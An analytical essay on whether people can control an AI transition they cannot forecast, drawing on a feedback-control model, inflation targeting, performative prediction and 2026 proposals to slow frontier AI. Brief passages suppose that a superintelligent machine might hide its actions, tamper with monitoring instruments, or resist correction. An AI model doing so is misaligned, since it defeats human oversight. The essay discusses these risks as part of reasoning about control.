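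Nobody knows how much further forecasters can improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films' box-office takings. Daniel Reeves, who worked on the study, thinks human forecasters may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The post responds that sports leagues deliberately keep their games hard to predict, and gives a 70% chance that AIs will forecast far better than the best people. But if some events are random, even a perfect forecaster can't predict them, and only intervention can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

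### Controlling what nobody can forecast

A commenter in Szabo's thread objected that whatever follows a singularity is by definition unpredictable and so "even less so controllable". This assumes that we must be able to predict something before we can control it. A simple example shows that we needn't predict it very far ahead. Let *x* be the distance between where things are and where we want them to be, and suppose that a random push ε, with an average of zero and a variance of 1, arrives at each step:

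*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + ε

The pushes add up, so after 50 steps the variance of *x* is 50 and a typical distance from the target is about 7. Nobody can forecast the position any better at the start, because nothing known then gives any clue to the later pushes. Now suppose that someone looks at the position at each step and undoes half the deviation:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = ½*x*ₜ + ε

Halving a deviation cuts its variance to a quarter, and each new push adds 1, so the variance *V* settles where *V* = ¼*V* + 1. This gives a variance of 1.33 and a typical distance of about 1.2. Anyone who knows about the corrections can forecast the position at step 50 about six times as precisely as before, even though the person making them never forecasts any of the pushes.

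The correction must go in the right direction. If the controller adds half the deviation at each step instead of subtracting it, the variance after 50 steps is about 3 × 10¹⁷, far worse than if the controller had done nothing. A controller who notices the mistake early can recover. Five steps in the wrong direction raise the variance to 45, and five in the right direction then bring it down to 1.4.

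The controller also has to see where things are. If each reading is off by about 10 units, undoing half of what the instrument shows leaves a variance of 35, which is not much better than 50 steps of neglect. Even a perfectly accurate reading can be out of date:

| Age of the reading when the controller acts | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|
| Current | 1.33 |
| One step old | 2.4 |
| Two steps old | 6.7 |
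| Three steps old | Grows without limit |

When its readings are three steps old, the controller keeps correcting deviations that no longer exist, and the swings get larger. Correcting only a quarter of the deviation would still hold the variance at 5.6.

Controlling an outcome requires observing the situation, having enough influence to change it, and knowing in which direction an action would change it. The last requirement is a prediction, but only of what would happen in the short term if the action were taken.

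The commenter also argued that anyone who hopes to monitor a higher intelligence must believe they are cleverer than it. Control doesn't always require greater intelligence, since a thermostat can keep a house warm in changing weather. But the weather has no goals, while a machine with a different goal from ours could hide what it was doing or tamper with the instruments. The errors in the readings would then no longer be random. This possibility is a much stronger reason to doubt that people could control a superintelligence than the claim that nobody can control what they can't predict.

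### What a fast transition would leave

The table measures delays in steps, so the same length of time is a longer and more harmful delay when change is faster. If output doubles every 15 years, as it roughly does now, the economy grows by about 10% in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law. If output doubled every month, as Hanson expects in his em scenario, the economy would grow to nearly 17 million times its size in those two years. Machines could measure and respond much faster than a legislature, but people would have to rely on them to report honestly on other machines.

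People could still influence the outcome of a fast transition if they acted early, before the process Vinge compared to an avalanche was under way. They could keep that influence longer if developers managed to build machines that accepted correction, though a machine with open-ended goals would have a reason to resist it.

Knowledge of which way an action shifts the outcome would probably decline most, because people often gain it by trying something and watching what happens. In the example, five wrong steps did no lasting harm because there was time for five right ones. If the transition lasted only a few steps, or if one wrong step could kill everyone, people would have to know the right direction beforehand.

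### Inflation targets

Central banks have used this kind of control for decades. New Zealand introduced the first formal inflation target in 1990, and dozens of countries followed. A bank announces a target, often 2% a year, and raises interest rates when inflation seems likely to exceed it. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which slows price rises. The full effect takes a year or two, so the bank needs to forecast inflation, but only about that far ahead.

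The bank can also unintentionally push inflation in the wrong direction. If inflation rises by one percentage point and the bank raises interest rates by only half a point, borrowing becomes cheaper once inflation is taken into account, which encourages more spending. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated in 2000 that America's central bank raised rates by only 0.83 points for each extra point of expected inflation before 1979, and by 2.15 points afterwards. By their account, American policy added to the inflation of the 1970s, though officials thought they were reducing it.

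Athanasios Orphanides disputed this. He used the economic figures officials had at the time instead of later revisions, and found that they had responded to inflation strongly enough. In his account, their mistake was to overestimate how much more the economy could produce before prices rose. Economists have had decades to study the data and still disagree about whether officials misjudged the economy or responded too weakly to inflation.

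Inflation became steadier after countries adopted inflation targets, but it also became steadier in countries without them. British inflation reached about 25% in 1975. Britain introduced a target in 1992, and from 1993 to 2007 its average inflation rate each year was between about 1% and 3%. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with 13 that did not. The seven improved more, but they had started with worse inflation. After allowing for this, Ball and Sheridan found no clear benefit from targets.

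In a 2008 study of 36 emerging economies, Carlos Eduardo Gonçalves and João Salles found that inflation fell more in countries with inflation targets, and that growth in those countries also became steadier. Perhaps an announced target helps most where people previously had little reason to trust the central bank.

These comparisons test the effect of formal targets more than the effect of controlling inflation. The United States had no formal target until 2012, but its central bank had already been raising interest rates to fight inflation for decades. Ball and Sheridan's result is therefore compatible with the view that correcting inflation works whether or not a bank announces a target.

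Intervention can reduce people's uncertainty while leaving expert forecasters with less to contribute. James Stock and Mark Watson showed in 2007 that the errors of even simple forecasts of American inflation had shrunk since the mid-1980s, but that elaborate models improved on them by less than before. The control example suggests why. If a bank could undo the whole deviation at every step, only the next random push would be left to forecast, and nobody can predict that. Errors would be small, but elaborate models would have no advantage over simple ones.

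Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson used bond prices to examine how investors' expectations of inflation many years ahead reacted to economic news. In the United States, which then had no formal inflation target, these expectations moved with surprises in the data. They barely moved in Sweden, or in Britain after its central bank became independent in 1997. Investors there seem to have expected the central banks to bring inflation back to target whatever happened in the meantime.

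In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following April. Energy prices then rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. It was back at the Bank's 2% target by May 2024, partly because energy prices had fallen. The Bank couldn't foresee the war, and its target couldn't prevent the war's first effects on prices. It could still respond afterwards because the economy, the currency and the Bank itself still existed.

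### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of these gases, so the damage was much smaller than it would otherwise have been. A forecaster judged only on whether the original projection came true would score badly, even though the warning was very useful.

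Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a public forecast of human behaviour can be accurate even when people react to it, which some economists had thought impossible. Suppose that the number of cars crossing a bridge tomorrow will be 9,000 minus half of whatever number the newspaper forecasts, because drivers avoid congestion. A forecast of 9,000 would be wrong, since only 4,500 cars would cross, but a forecast of 6,000 would be correct.

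The proof requires outcomes to stay within fixed limits and to change continuously as the forecast changes. On a square graph of outcomes against forecasts, a continuous line from one side to the other must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. If drivers instead all stay at home when the forecast exceeds 5,000 and all set out otherwise, no forecast of how many will drive can come true. The forecaster also has to know how people will react, which is often the hard part.

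This result is more reassuring about a world of many powers than about one controlled by a single ruler (a singleton). Thousands of different drivers together respond to a forecast fairly smoothly, and different traders or companies might do the same. But a single ruler who reads the forecast and does the opposite responds abruptly, like the drivers who all stay at home.

Sometimes any one of several conflicting forecasts would come true if it were published and believed. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If they expect it to survive, they leave their money in and it survives, so a trusted forecaster who publishes either prediction helps bring it about. Something similar could happen before the transition if AI companies hear that their rivals will never slow down. Each would then have a reason not to slow down either, and the forecast would come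 true partly because they believed it.

Computer scientists call this performative prediction. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt analysed it in a 2020 paper with that title. One of their examples is a bank that uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. It charges people it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens if a forecaster repeatedly retrains a model on data that the previous version influenced. They proved that the model settles down if

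ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the penalty for error curves, and β limits how abruptly that penalty's slope can change. In plain terms, the world must not react too strongly to the forecast.

Suppose the newspaper forecasts that traffic on the bridge will match the previous day's. If its first forecast is 9,000 cars, then 4,500, 6,750 and 5,625 cross on successive days, approaching 6,000. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that traffic is 15,000 minus one and a half times the forecast, a forecast of 6,000 would still come true. But if the first forecast is 7,000, then 4,500, 8,250 and 2,625 cars cross on successive days. Each correction overshoots by more than the last, as with the controller who relied on old readings.

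Even when a model's predictions stabilize, the outcome may be bad. A bank that charges a borrower a ruinous rate can predict default very accurately, because the rate makes default likely. If governments came to rely on a few AI forecasters and judged them only on accuracy, they could reward forecasts that made the future easier to predict but also made people's lives worse.

### Rivals, early choices and bad targets

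The control example has one controller, but governments and companies would try to steer the transition toward different outcomes. Suppose that one power wants *x* to be 10 and another wants it to be −10, and that each corrects a quarter of the deviation from its own target at every step. The position settles around zero with a variance of 1.33, so the outcome is predictable even though neither power wanted it. If each instead corrects 110% of the deviation, either power alone would keep *x* very close to its target, but together they overshoot by more at each step, and the variance grows without limit.

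A slowdown in one country may also slow its rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though by less. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead, but this is a forecast about a policy that nobody has tried.

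The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a new technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, he noted that a British royal commission in the early twentieth century considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with motor cars.

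A calculation shows how this dilemma limits control. Suppose that people's leverage falls steadily from 100% to nothing over ten years, while the chance that they know the right direction rises steadily from 50% to 100%. At the start, acting is as likely to do harm as good, so its expected benefit is zero. After ten years, they know the right direction but have no leverage left to act on it. The best time to act is after five years, when they have half their leverage and a 75% chance of being right. The expected benefit is then a quarter of what it would have been if they had known the right direction at the start.

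If people could slow the technology so that their leverage lasted 20 years, while they kept learning at the same rate, the best time to act would be after ten years, and the benefit would double from a quarter to a half. But if they can learn about advanced AI only by building it, a slowdown also delays what they learn, and the maximum benefit stays at a quarter. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn during it.

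The 2026 proposals to slow the most advanced AI are meant to leave enough time for correction. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says society may need "the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed one within nine hours that day. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies limit their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. That would help with observation, but Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that the companies have no binding deal, that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit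 should be, and that a model can become more capable without its perplexity changing. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, includes a speed limit on AI that improves itself among its principles for legislation, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, though smaller research projects continue. Even a short delay could help if those engineers learn something useful, but one company's voluntary delay doesn't show that rivals can slow down together.

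Successful control can also make things worse if people choose the wrong target. Suppose a government holds *x* steady at a point 10 units from the best position. The variance is only 1.33, but the average squared distance from the best position is 101, about twice what it would be after 50 steps without control. Lock-in would similarly make the later world very predictable, whether the locked-in values were good or terrible, and human extinction before 2200 would make that year's population easy to predict.

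Branwen's advice to intervene to make a prediction come true is therefore sensible only if people would want the predicted outcome anyway. If they don't yet know what to want, they may do better to keep several outcomes possible, which makes forecasts less accurate but gives them a chance to correct their mistakes.

### Preparing without predicting

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who wrote about the social effects of nanotechnology, called predictability irrelevant. In a passage Bostrom quotes, they argue that preparing for the future "obviously does not require accurate prediction". They say it requires knowledge to act on, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt in time.

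Bostrom replied that all of these depend on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and attention to the present is useful only if present events are a guide to later ones. Telling which institutions will adapt well also takes some foresight. He agreed that flexible plans, and policies that work in many circumstances, are often a good idea, but he thought people should also try to improve their forecasts, including forecasts of what their own actions will do. He added that people can avoid some traps only if they see them in advance.

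The control example partly supports Crow and Sarewitz, because the controller keeps the system near the target for 50 steps while forecasting only the effect of its next correction. But it supports Bostrom about that one step, because the controller has to assume that a push to the left will still move the system left. A structural break could make that assumption false. For example, teaching people to program raises their wages while companies need programmers, but it could have almost no effect on their wages once machines write all the programs.

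Bostrom's point about traps matters even more for the transition. People can correct reversible mistakes as they notice them, but they need to foresee irreversible ones. Those preparing for superintelligence therefore need to know which steps they couldn't take back, such as giving machines sole control of weapons or releasing a system that can copy itself faster than anyone can delete it. They may not need to know what kind of society will follow. Identifying the irreversible steps is much easier than forecasting the world after a singularity, and researchers can start on it now.
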